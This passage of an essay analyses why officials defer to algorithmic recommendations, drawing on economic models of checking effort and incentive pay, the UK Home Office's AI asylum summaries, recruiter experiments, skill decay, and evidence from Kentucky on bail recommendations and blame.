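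The AI then sends one of two messages. The more common one, sent 80% of the time, raises the probability of the routine category to 70% and lowers that of each serious category to 10%. Guessing "routine" is now worth 3.5, and guessing a serious category is worth 3.0. The official starts giving the routine answer and puts less effort into distinguishing the serious cases. Her average effort falls from 0.40 to 0.22, and the quality of her decisions falls from 4.594 to 4.567. Chen and colleagues call this attention dilution.

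The loss is only 0.6%, so the example shows that dilution is possible but not that it is large. With entropy costs, dilution cannot happen in sorting problems of this kind if all categories matter equally or if there are only three categories. A benefits office that sorts claims into several urgent queues and one routine queue has a structure that permits dilution.

### Easier advice and easier evidence

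So far we have assumed that the official absorbs the advice without effort. Chen and colleagues also let her choose how closely to interpret it, with closer interpretation taking more effort, and find that making interpretation easier can lead to worse decisions. In the treatment example, if interpreting the AI's output took more effort per unit of information than examining the patient, the doctor would ignore the output and investigate as before, and quality would be 0.364. If interpretation took no effort, she would take the output in fully and stop investigating, and quality would fall to 0.300. In another of their examples, decisions are even worse over a range of effort levels in between, because the official learns less from the advice but remains sure enough not to look further.

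The maze experiments do not contradict this, because drawing the AI's path made its suggestion easier to check. Chen and colleagues make the advice easier to understand but leave the evidence just as hard to gather.

All these theorems assume that the official knows how reliable the tool is and updates her beliefs correctly. They also assume that she and the public rank outcomes the same way and disagree only about how much effort she should make. If the caseworker overestimates the tool's reliability, she will stop reading when she feels 91.5% sure, even though the evidence justifies less confidence, and the two-state guarantee will no longer protect the claimant.

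### A summary in place of the file

A tool can affect what an official reads without recommending a decision. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool, used by the UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, relies on a language model to summarise the interviews in which asylum seekers explain why they fear returning home. Transcripts can exceed 50 pages. The caseworker still decides the claim, but omissions from a summary can be harder to notice than the benefits algorithm's errors. A wrong recommendation may conflict with a letter in the file, whereas a caseworker cannot tell from the summary alone that a fact is missing.

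The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots in 2024. Sixty caseworkers used the tool in the first pilot and 45 in the second, and each comparison group had 15. Users reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average. A sample check found that a similar share of decisions met the quality standard in both groups. None of the 11 users interviewed thought that the tool's summaries had influenced their decisions.

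This is weak evidence that the tool is safe. Specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the comparison of decisions covers only summaries that passed. The time figures came from the caseworkers' own logs, and the Home Office warned that the pilots were small and the offices unrepresentative. Caseworkers may have saved the 23 minutes by finding their way around a familiar transcript faster, which is the tool's purpose, or by reading less of it. Chen and colleagues recommend that audits record how much evidence people review after receiving advice, as well as what they decide. Such a record would help to distinguish between these explanations.

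The pilot version also gave no references to the transcript, because its designers wanted to keep it technically simple. Some users said the lack of references limited the time they saved, and 23% of the 26 survey respondents, which would be six people, were not fully confident in the summaries. In the models' terms, the tool made the advice easy to absorb but did not make it easier to check.

An asylum caseworker must by law consider all the material facts, so she may not skip evidence to save effort, as officials in the models do. In March 2026, lawyers instructed by Open Rights Group, a digital rights group, published a legal opinion, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*. They objected that the Home Office's tools create new text instead of indexing the original, and so "funnel, filter and regurgitate" facts that may decide a claim. They found no clear guidance telling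 caseworkers to consider all the original material in full. If a caseworker relied on a summary that omitted a relevant fact, her decision could be unlawful because she had ignored relevant evidence or made a material error of fact.

The opinion also argues that fairness entitles applicants to know that the Home Office is using AI and to see the summaries, so that they can correct them, since they know their own stories best. It lists further risks under data protection law, the ban on returning people to torture or inhuman treatment, and the Home Office's duty to make proper enquiries about its own tools. The opinion is the view of lawyers advising a campaigning organisation, not a court ruling.

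Norris (2026), the responsible minister, stated in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that quality checks assess whether they considered every document submitted. Alsherif and Deen (2026) object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers do not have to verify the tool's output against the original. Both statements can be true. A rule that requires reading does not change how much effort reading takes, and a caseworker who thinks the summary is probably complete has less reason to follow the rule closely.

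The tool went into operation in late April 2026, and all asylum caseworkers now have it. Specialists no longer screen every summary. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July, about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. Of these, 22% failed a first assessment, and 30 of the 56 that went to a second stage failed there. It is unclear what counted as a failure, so these rates are not directly comparable with the pilot's 9%. They suggest, however, that caseworkers now receive flawed summaries that would have been withheld in the pilot. A caseworker who relied on the published 9% might also think the tool more reliable than it is, contrary to what the theorems assume.

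Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, found that the Home Office planned no independent audit of the tool and urged it to suspend the tool's use. Later that month, Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relayed WIRED's report that the borders and immigration inspector had asked the campaigners for information while choosing topics for next year's inspections. The inspector would not confirm any topic. The Home Office replied that caseworkers cannot use the tools in isolation and that it had already promised to publish updated evaluations.

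## Why more accurate algorithms weaken the incentive to check

A ministry that worries about unread files might hope to solve the problem by buying a more accurate algorithm. Fewer claimants would then face a wrong recommendation, but the caseworker would also have less reason to look for the errors that remain. Rearranging the checking condition gives the personal stake she needs before reading is worthwhile:

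s ≥ c/(p·q).

With c = 6 and q = 0.8, the caseworker needs a stake of 150 to make checking worthwhile when 5% of recommendations are wrong, 750 at 1% and 7,500 at 0.1%. Her actual stake is 100, and a more accurate algorithm doesn't raise it. In the table, the public's loss is 500 for each wrong decision, plus the caseworker's effort if she reads the evidence.

| Wrong recommendations | Stake needed | Does she read? | Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Public's loss per file |
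|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 94 | Yes | 16 | 14 |
| 5% | 150 | No | 50 | 25 |
| 1% | 750 | No | 10 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 7,500 | No | 1 | 0.5 |

When the algorithm's error rate falls from 8% to 5%, it drops below the official's threshold of 7.5%, so she stops reading the evidence and wrong decisions triple. Claimants would suffer fewer wrong decisions than they did at 8% only if the error rate fell below 1.6%. Counting the effort she saves, the public would be better off than at 8% only if the rate fell below 2.8%.

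The number of wrong decisions jumps because the official in this model reads each file either fully or not at all. If she can skim, as in Lijo's model, she gradually cuts her reading time as the algorithm improves, from 2.8 minutes per file when its error rate is 8% to none at 3.7% or below. Between those rates, a better algorithm would save her time but not reduce wrong decisions, which would stay at about 37 per 1,000 because her shorter reading exactly cancels the improvement. That result depends on the formula for how quickly a reader finds errors, and Lijo reports that the final error rate does not stay constant under other formulas.

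### When a better algorithm leaves the principal worse off

Athey and colleagues ask whether a principal who foresees this reaction would want the best algorithm available, and whether the human or the AI should have the right to decide. In their model, the human's favourite project is worth b to the human and αB to the principal. The principal's favourite is worth B to the principal and βb to the human. α and β, both between zero and one, measure how well each party's favourite suits the other. Doing nothing is worth zero to both, and choosing blindly is worse.

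The principal first gives either the AI or the human the right to decide, and the human then chooses how much effort to make. The human has a probability e of learning what the projects are worth, which takes effort g(e). The AI has a probability E of learning this and, if it does, identifies the project the principal likes best. The party without the right to decide reports what it has learned, and the other chooses a project.

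If the human decides, the expected payoffs are

principal: e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B,

human: e·b + (1 − e)·E·β·b − g(e).

The terms with (1 − e) represent rubber-stamping of the AI's project. If the AI decides, the payoffs are

principal: E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B,

human: E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − g(e).

The human adds effort until a little more would be as burdensome as it is useful. Writing g′(e) for the burden of that last bit of effort, the conditions are

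(1 − Eβ)·b = g′(e) under human authority,

(1 − E)·b = g′(e) under AI authority.

The left-hand side of each condition falls as E rises (provided β is above zero), so a better AI reduces the human's effort whether the human or the AI makes the final decision. Effort is at least as high under human authority, because the human can use what they learn to get b when the AI's choice would have given them only βb. Under AI authority, the human's work is wasted whenever the AI finds an answer.

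For example, let b = B = 1, β = 1, α = 0.8 and g(e) = e²/2. Then g′(e) = e, and both conditions give e = 1 − E.

| Chance that the AI finds the answer (E) | Human effort (e) | Principal's payoff if the human decides | Principal's payoff if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

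An AI that finds the answer half the time leaves the principal with 0.65 or 0.70, compared with 0.80 without an AI. The principal benefits from the AI only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time when it decides, or more than 80% of the time when the human decides. The example assumes an unrealistically capable human, who finds the answer every time without an AI. Athey and colleagues' general model rules this out by making the last step to certainty prohibitively hard.

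In this example, the AI should always have authority, because the human works equally hard either way. That changes if the human likes the principal's favourite only half as much as their own (β = 0.5). At E = 0.5, effort under human authority rises to 0.75 and the principal's payoff to 0.725, compared with 0.70 if the AI decides. In Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI*, Athey explains that a firm may want to let people make decisions that an AI would make better, because being in charge motivates them to pay attention.

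Athey and colleagues distinguish four types of AI that a principal might choose.

| Type | Who decides | Circumstances | What the principal wants from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | AI | The AI performs very well | The best performance possible |
| Augmentation | Human | The AI is fairly weak, the human shares the principal's aims, and effort reacts little to the AI's quality | Better performance |
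| Unreliable | AI | The AI is fairly strong, the human's aims differ, and effort reacts strongly | Worse performance than is feasible |
| Antagonistic | Human | The AI is fairly weak, the human shares the principal's aims, and effort reacts strongly | A bias towards projects the human dislikes |

If the law requires an official to decide, a ministry can choose only between augmentation and antagonism. Antagonism means deliberately biasing the algorithm to keep caseworkers attentive, which a ministry could hardly defend, since some claimants would receive the biased decisions. Before paying for extra accuracy, a ministry should find out how much less of the evidence its staff will read.

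The harm in this model arises because the human chooses how hard to work before learning what the AI has found. If the human in the example could wait for the AI's report, they would do nothing when it had an answer and work at full effort when it had none. The principal would receive E + (1 − E)·0.8, which is 0.90 at E = 0.5, and every improvement in the AI would help. The guarantee for problems with two states, in the previous section, also requires the advice to arrive first. The caseworker sees the recommendation before she opens the file, but the benefits algorithm always recommends something, and she cannot tell from the word "refuse" on her screen whether it got this case wrong. An accurate confidence score would bring her closer to the position of the human who can wait.

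Effort saved on one case can also go to other cases. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited capacity among projects. As the AI improves, the worker spends less effort on each project and completes more of them, and total performance rises if the worker judges the AI's ability accurately. A worker who overrates the AI cuts effort too far, and over some range a more capable AI then lowers total performance. A worker who underrates it still gains, but more slowly. In a benefits office with a backlog, leaving files unread could therefore let caseworkers pay other claimants sooner, provided the caseworkers know how often the algorithm is wrong.

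### What it would take to pay for vigilance

The principal could instead try to raise the official's stake. Wharton professors Bastani and Cachon studied this option in 2025 and found what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a firm that wants employees to inspect an AI's output must pay them much more as the AI becomes more reliable, because the work they review is almost always correct. Even when people and AI together would produce the best results, the firm may rationally delay adopting the AI, rely on it alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps staff engaged.

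Suppose the caseworker's only stake is a reward for each correct decision. At an error rate of 5%, the reward must be 150 to make her read the files. She would collect it on 99% of files if she read them and on 95% if she didn't, so nearly all the money would reward decisions the algorithm had already got right. The ministry would pay an average of 148.5 per file for 6 units of effort. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would pay about 7,500 for the same effort. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, call this a free-riding effect. Better AI makes success more likely even when workers shirk, so they earn more than is needed to compensate them for their effort.

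Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the difficulty is general. Their worker faces the checking problem with a choice of effort levels, and q rises with effort. The employer sees only which answers were correct, and payments cannot be negative. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers and the worker is indifferent to risk, then sustaining any given level of effort requires an expected payment of at least

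C/p,

where C depends on the effort required. For any other rule based on correct answers, provided that an extra correct answer never lowers pay, the expected payment must be at least

μ⁻¹(C·ln(1/p)),

where μ converts money into the worker's utility and C is a different constant. This also grows without limit as p approaches zero. The theorem covers random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy and comparisons with colleagues' answers.

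The second bound is much less demanding than the first, because when p falls from 5% to 0.1%, 1/p becomes 50 times larger while ln(1/p) only slightly more than doubles. Pooling files can therefore save a lot of money. At an error rate of 0.1%, the ministry could offer the caseworker a single bonus if all of her next 1,000 decisions are correct. Her chance of getting them all right is 37% if she reads nothing and 82% if she reads everything, so a bonus of about 13,300 would be enough, or 13.3 per file instead of 7,500. But someone would have to check all 1,000 files to find out whether she had earned it, which would take as much reading as she was meant to do herself. If the error rate then fell to 0.01%, the bonus for the same number of files would have to rise to about 80,000.

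These results depend largely on the ban on negative payments. A fine of 150 for each wrong decision would motivate the caseworker as strongly as a reward of 150 for each correct one. If she read every file, she would lose only 1.5 units per file on average, however accurate the algorithm became. But the individual fine would have to grow as the algorithm improved. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would be worth 7,500 minutes, or 125 hours, of work, and it would fall on a caseworker who had read the file and missed the error. Few ministries could impose such a fine on salaried staff. Yin and colleagues avoid both huge rewards and fines by planting errors for workers to find, so that the incentive no longer depends on p.

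Knowledge at Wharton also reports that organisations benefit when an AI is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose the benefits algorithm still errs in 5% of cases, or 50 of every 1,000 files, but 41 of those errors occur in 100 files from people who recently changed jobs. The caseworker would find it well worth reading those 100 files, catching about 33 of the 50 errors for 600 units of effort. When the same errors are spread evenly, she reads nothing. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon calls knowing when to rely on the AI a "third skill", alongside reviewing its output and fixing it.

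### Recruiters with better and worse AI

An experiment with professional recruiters partly tests these ideas. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through a freelance platform to each assess 44 applications for a software engineering job. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew which candidates were above the required standard. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

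Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with an AI whose recommendations were right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy, and the recruiters practised with feedback before assessing the 32 applications that counted. The table compares the three most informative groups. Its figures are adjusted for the recruiters' characteristics and exclude 19 recruiters, spread evenly over all groups, who failed an attention check.

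| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy on a ten-point scale | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 |

As the models predict, recruiters with the better AI followed it more often and spent about 11 seconds less on each application. However, they opened about as many sections of each CV, so it is not clear that they looked at less evidence. The evidence that better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker. The gap of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The gap on the ten-point scale, which also accounts for recruiters' confidence, is borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

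Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters using the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted all its recommendations. They overrode 26% of them and were right 74% of the time, which implies that about seven in ten overrides replaced a correct recommendation with a mistake. By that measure, they deferred too little. Dell'Acqua's own model, in which a more precise AI can worsen decisions, assumes that anyone who makes the effort gets the answer right, but recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time. They had little to add because the CVs and the algorithms came from the same survey data, whereas a benefits caseworker may find a letter that the algorithm never processed.

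Other experiments also found that people add less than expected. Wharton describes a study by Moehring and collaborators in which radiologists performed about as well with an AI tool as without it, although the tool alone outperformed roughly three quarters of them. The radiologists gave the tool's predictions too little weight and overlooked that these were based on much of the same evidence as their own. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) reports that in a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, AI alone did better than people and AI combined.

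Collins also objects that the recruiters' instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the worse one had performed "well" and made "some". This wording may have influenced them more than the ten-point difference in the AIs' accuracy did. Collins wants a replication that varies these phrases separately, and expects the differences in recruiters' time and effort to hold up better than the difference in their accuracy.

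### Losing the ability to check

In the checking model, q, the chance that reading reveals an error, is constant. In practice it depends on skill, which caseworkers maintain by reading files. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) adds this link between effort and skill to a model in which a worker's skill, effort and AI assistance combine into a total input. More input raises output, but with diminishing returns, so the worker aims for a certain level of input and makes only the effort needed to reach it. If skill is fixed, additional AI assistance replaces effort one for one until the worker makes none. Further assistance then raises output, so adding assistance never lowers output.

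In the full model, workers' skill rises or falls over time, and effort makes a rise more likely. Workers choose their effort without considering its effect on their future skill. Aouad and colleagues prove that more AI assistance can then reduce average output in the long run. For example, in an office where the target input is 10, half the staff might have a skill of 14 and need no effort, while the other half have a skill of 6 and make 4 units of effort, so the average input is 12. An AI worth 2 units lifts the skilled group to 16 and lets the others halve their effort. If the less skilled then improve so slowly that eventually only one person in ten is highly skilled, the average falls to 10.6, even though nobody at either skill level does worse than before.

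Aouad and colleagues find a second way that a more capable AI can reduce output. If an AI that sometimes fails becomes more capable but fails just as often, workers put in less effort, so they have less to fall back on when it fails. Whether this outweighs the benefit depends on how quickly the returns to additional input diminish. Both results assume that AI assistance can substitute for skill, an assumption that fits drafting a letter better than judging whether a letter is genuine.

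Lost skill makes the caseworker's deference harder to reverse. If lack of practice reduced her q from 0.8 to 0.5, the stake she needed at an error rate of 5% would rise from 150 to 240. If the algorithm later deteriorated, she would start reading again only when its error rate reached 12%, compared with 7.5% before her skill declined.

Some evidence suggests that the loss is real. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a multicentre colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. After AI-assisted detection became routine, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' effort could also explain the fall. Aouad and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin, in which software developers who learned a new programming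 library with AI help scored 17% lower on later tests of understanding. Developers who asked the AI conceptual questions or adapted its suggestions themselves kept learning, while those who passively delegated did not. This trial concerns learning a new skill, which may differ from keeping an old one.

An organisation may let skill decline even if it foresees the consequences. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation decides how much practice to fund for staff who work alongside an automated checker. A better checker makes human skill less useful while the checker is working, so the organisation lowers its expected costs by funding less practice. In a numerical example, an organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, and one with the weakest detects 86.8%. When the checker first fails, the organisation that had the best one detects only 21.5% of errors,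 while the one that had the weakest detects 75.0%. Retraining narrows the gap to 6 percentage points within ten periods, but too late for the decisions made in the meantime. The figures come from chosen assumptions, not from a real organisation.

Regulators in some safety-critical professions require practice. According to Gan and Gan, American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status, and airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Such rules may not ensure that people practise the skill that matters, such as flying manually. In 2016, US auditors found that the aviation regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so. Tambe, a Wharton professor, suggests removing access to AI from time to time. A benefits office could do something similar by setting aside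 some files for caseworkers to decide without a recommendation.

### Whether rare errors make deference harmless

An algorithm that rarely errs rarely needs checking, as long as the public's loss from a wrong decision, S, is below c/(p·q). This condition holds in the caseworker's office when the error rate is 1%.

The objection fails when mistakes are serious enough. If a wrong decision does 10,000 units of harm, as returning a refugee to danger might, and the error rate is 0.1%, reading a file is worth 0.001 × 0.8 × 10,000 = 8 units to the public. That is more than the 6 units of effort it takes. But an official would need a personal stake of 7,500 units to read it, so her deference is likely to be harmful.

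Even then, the public is much better off with the more accurate algorithm. It loses 10 units per file when officials don't check that algorithm's recommendations, but would lose 106 with an algorithm that errs in 5% of cases, even if officials read every file. Harmful deference forgoes a further gain of 2 units per file, so a ministry that had to choose between accuracy and vigilance should choose accuracy.

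That further gain is also easily lost. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so q may fall as the algorithm improves. If it fell below 0.6, reading would no longer be worth 6 units even with 10,000 at stake. False alarms matter even more. If overriding a correct recommendation did as much harm as accepting a wrong one, an official who overrode just one in every 5,000 correct recommendations would cancel the gain. Reading makes more sense when one mistake does more harm than the other, as when a wrong refusal puts someone's life at risk and a wrong approval does not.

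The objection also assumes that somebody knows the error rate. By the standard calculation that Lijo uses, someone would have to check about 3,000 recommendations and find every one correct to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.1%. If officials have stopped reading because the algorithm seems reliable, they no longer make these checks in their daily work. The ministry would have to commission them separately and repeat them whenever the benefit rules, the data or the software changed.

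## How blame and liability make disagreement costly

So far, the caseworker has lost the same amount, s, from a wrong decision whether she followed the algorithm or overrode it. In practice, officials are often blamed more for a wrong decision when they overrode the algorithm. A caseworker who wrongly refused a claim on the algorithm's recommendation can point to that recommendation, while one who wrongly overrode it can point only to her own judgement. Cover is the protection from blame that an official has when a wrong decision followed the recommendation.

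### How cover changes the caseworker's choice

Suppose cover reduces the caseworker's loss from a wrongly accepted recommendation from 100 to 40. Reading a file is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 40 = 1.6 to her instead of 4, while the effort is still 6. The public would still gain 20 from her reading it. She would read the files only if the algorithm were wrong in more than 18.75% of cases, compared with 7.5% without cover. If it were wrong in 15% of cases, she would read them without cover, when reading is worth 12 to her, but not with cover, when it is worth 4.8.

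Cover also affects what she does with evidence she has read. Suppose she finds an employer's letter of doubtful authenticity, which leaves a 65% chance that the recommended refusal is wrong. Accepting the refusal has an expected loss of 0.65 × 40 = 26. Overriding it has an expected loss of 0.35 × 100 = 35, because she has no cover for a mistaken override. So she signs a refusal that she thinks is probably wrong. She would override it only if the chance of an error were above 100/140, or 71%. If both mistakes harm the public equally, the public would want her to override whenever that chance is above 50%. An official who expects to leave such errors standing has a lower q, and so even less reason to open the file.

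*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) gives examples of officials and professionals who seem to think this way. Judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. After a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, a district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment. A school therapist worried about letting someone go after software had labelled them high-risk. These are anecdotes, and the New York judges cited a statute, not an algorithm. But the examples fit the Canadian survey described earlier, in which judges and lawyers preferred to use tools they did not find especially reliable.

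### Recommendations that change the price of a mistake

Albright cites a model by McLaughlin and Spiess in which a recommendation changes the official's preferences as well as her beliefs. The official chooses between a safe action, such as detaining a defendant before trial, and a risky one, such as releasing him. Detaining someone who would have behaved well costs her a, and releasing someone who then offends costs her b. If she released him against a recommendation to detain, she suffers an additional loss Δ when he offends. She detains if the probability of an offence, given everything she knows, is above

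a/(a + b + Δ).

If a and b are both 1 and Δ is zero, the threshold for detention is a 50% chance of misbehaving. If Δ is 3, so that a bad release harms her four times as much when it went against the recommendation, the threshold falls to 20%. She then detains some defendants who have almost an 80% chance of behaving well.

The additional loss may come from institutions. A bad outcome can trigger an audit, and courts in malpractice cases consider whether a doctor departed from accepted practice. The loss may also come from loss aversion, if people treat the recommended action as their reference point and feel losses from departing from it more strongly than gains. The model includes a matching loss for safe actions taken against risky recommendations, but McLaughlin and Spiess expect that loss to be smaller in many settings. A detained defendant cannot show that he would have behaved well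 if released, so nobody learns of the mistake. In a benefits office, auditors may find a wrongful payment, while a wrongful refusal often goes unnoticed. Officials would then risk the most blame when they pay against a recommendation to refuse, which is the override that wrongly refused claimants need.

One example in the paper shows how much damage this can do. A judge and an algorithm have different information, each in the form of a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A released defendant offends if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends detention if its number is above 0.5, and the judge sees only that recommendation and her own number. If a and b are 1, and Δ is 3 where there is extra blame, the example implies these results.

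| Errors per 800 defendants | Needless detentions | Releases that go wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Recommendation without extra blame | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Recommendation with extra blame | 89 | 29 | 118 |
| Extra blame, fewer recommendations to detain | 79 | 36 | 115 |
| Extra blame, with a neutral option | 45 | 28 | 73 |

Extra blame prevents 21 bad releases but causes 39 needless detentions. The recommendation still helps in this example, however large Δ becomes. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in other settings a recommendation can be worse than none, for instance when the judge has much more information than the algorithm but is afraid to use it.

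The first remedy is to make the algorithm less conservative, so that it recommends the safe action less often than it would if officials weighed its advice impartially. In the example, the best design recommends detention for 42% of defendants instead of 50%, which prevents only three errors. The second remedy is to have the algorithm recommend release when its number is low, detention when it is high, and nothing in between, where the judge faces no extra blame. This brings total errors down to 73. Most of the improvement comes from better information, because the judge learns more from three possible messages than from two. Even without extra blame, adding the neutral option would cut errors from 100 to about 67.

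A judge who sees a full risk score may treat a high score as a recommendation to detain. McLaughlin and Spiess show that withholding some scores can improve decisions when blame depends on the score, although it could only do harm if officials used scores impartially. In another of their examples, the two numbers determine only the probability of an offence. If Δ is 3, withholding scores between about 40% and 60% removes roughly two thirds of the errors that extra blame adds. The calculation assumes that judges treat a missing score as neutral, but a judge who suspected that it meant high risk might still detain.

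The judge in this model gets her own information without effort, so the harm comes only from her failure to use it. Withholding a recommendation could do more good where officials have to read a file first. Suppose the algorithm makes no recommendation on difficult claims, and the caseworker's best guess on those would be wrong at least 10% of the time. She has no recommendation to shield her from blame, so reading the file is worth at least 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 to her, which exceeds the effort. If the algorithm made a recommendation with the same 10% error rate, reading would be worth 3.2 and she would not do it.

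McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a burden that falls on every override, even a correct one. An official may then follow a recommendation she knows is wrong. If the awkward questions after an override count as a loss of 50 units, and the caseworker stands to lose only 40 by signing the wrongful refusal because the recommendation gives her cover, she does better to sign. A duty to write reasons only for overrides can have the same effect.

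### Bail decisions in Kentucky

A test of whether recommendations affect officials through blame should add a recommendation without changing the underlying prediction. A change in Kentucky's bail law in June 2011 came close to doing this. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court employee phones a judge and describes the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge decides in a few minutes whether to demand money bail, which the defendant must pay to leave jail before trial.

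Kentucky already had an algorithm that scored defendants from 0 to 24 using 12 yes-or-no questions, such as whether they had pending cases or had missed court dates. Judges could hear whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but not the score itself. The new law recommended release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a short reason over the phone, such as "flight risk".

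Albright compares two theories of what the recommendation did. Under the first, recommendations matter only because they convey predictions. The judges already had access to the risk levels, so their decisions should not have changed. Under the second, a recommendation reduces the penalty a judge faces for a visible mistake. In Albright's model, a judge who demands money bail may be criticized for detaining someone, while a judge who does not may be criticized if the defendant is arrested again or misses court. Suppose demanding money bail carries an expected penalty of 5 for the judge, and misconduct after forgoing it carries a penalty of 40. She forgoes money bail if the chance of misconduct is below 5/40, or 12.5%. If the recommendation halves the 40 to 20, the threshold rises to 25%. The second theory therefore predicts more lenient decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants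 but no change for high-risk ones.

The second prediction held in data on more than 130,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. From a baseline of 31%, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones. The increase appeared at every risk score from 0 to 13.

A judge might still treat the two groups differently for other reasons, so Albright also compares cases just below and just above the high-risk line. Before the law, judges were 6.5 percentage points more likely to forgo money bail just below the line than just above it, because defendants below it had a better risk label and fewer previous felony convictions. The gap grew to 12.7 points afterwards, so the estimated effect of the recommendation on borderline cases is 6.2 points.

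This estimate may be slightly too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright corrects for this using the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The gap there grew only from 7.9 to 9.9 points, which suggests that judges had already used the risk levels in about 80% of cases. With this correction, the effect on borderline cases is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40% from a base of 16%.

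| Group | Initial rate of release without money bail | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|
| All low-risk and moderate-risk cases | 31% | 15 points |
| Borderline cases, after the correction | 16% | 4.6–6.2 points |
| Minor charges, no risk factors | 66% | 14–15 points |

The last group provides a further check. A judge hardly needs an algorithm to see that someone with a minor charge and no criminal record is low-risk, so the label would have added little to what she knew. Yet these defendants benefited too. Albright also excluded offences for which the same law directed police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, because that change would have altered the mix of cases.

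The study is strong evidence that a recommendation can influence decisions in ways other than by informing them, but weaker evidence that judges followed it to protect themselves from blame, because Albright did not measure blame. The recommendation was part of a statute, so judges may have followed it out of respect for the legislature or because it told them how much risk the legislature would tolerate. Some may have wanted to avoid giving a reason for departing from it, though a few words would have been enough. Albright describes the results as consistent with reduced liability and, in an undated abstract, refers more broadly to a change in the cost of certain decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* gives some independent support for the role of blame. It finds that judges follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before a contested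 election.

Even with this cover, judges still demanded money bail in more than half of the cases where the law recommended against it. The share without money bail rose by 15 points, from 31% to 46%. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who were released rose by only four points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. Releases may have risen less than the change in bail decisions would suggest because some defendants would have paid bail and been released anyway.

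The study also does not establish that judges examined cases less. The phone calls were short both before and after the law, and the data do not record what was discussed. Kentucky's legislature wanted fewer people in jail, so the change may even have served the public interest as legislators saw it. McLaughlin and Spiess make the same point in theory. If officials weigh the two kinds of error differently from the principal, attachment to the recommendation can bring their decisions closer to what the principal wants. A benefits office whose caseworkers refuse too many claims for fear of wrongful payments might improve its decisions by protecting them from blame when they follow a recommendation to pay. But the caseworkers would then have less reason to look for claims that the algorithm wrongly recommends paying.

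### Unequal responses by race

In a 2024 version of the study, Albright estimated that the recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, judges had treated low-risk and moderate-risk defendants of both races similarly. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 points more likely to avoid money bail. The gap also appeared between defendants with identical risk scores, so differences in the scores cannot explain it. The 2025 version omits this analysis.

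Most of the gap arose because judges responded differently to the law. When Albright accounted for each judge's own response, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants followed the lenient recommendation less, and their response was 4.1 points weaker for every additional 10 percentage points of Black defendants in their caseload.

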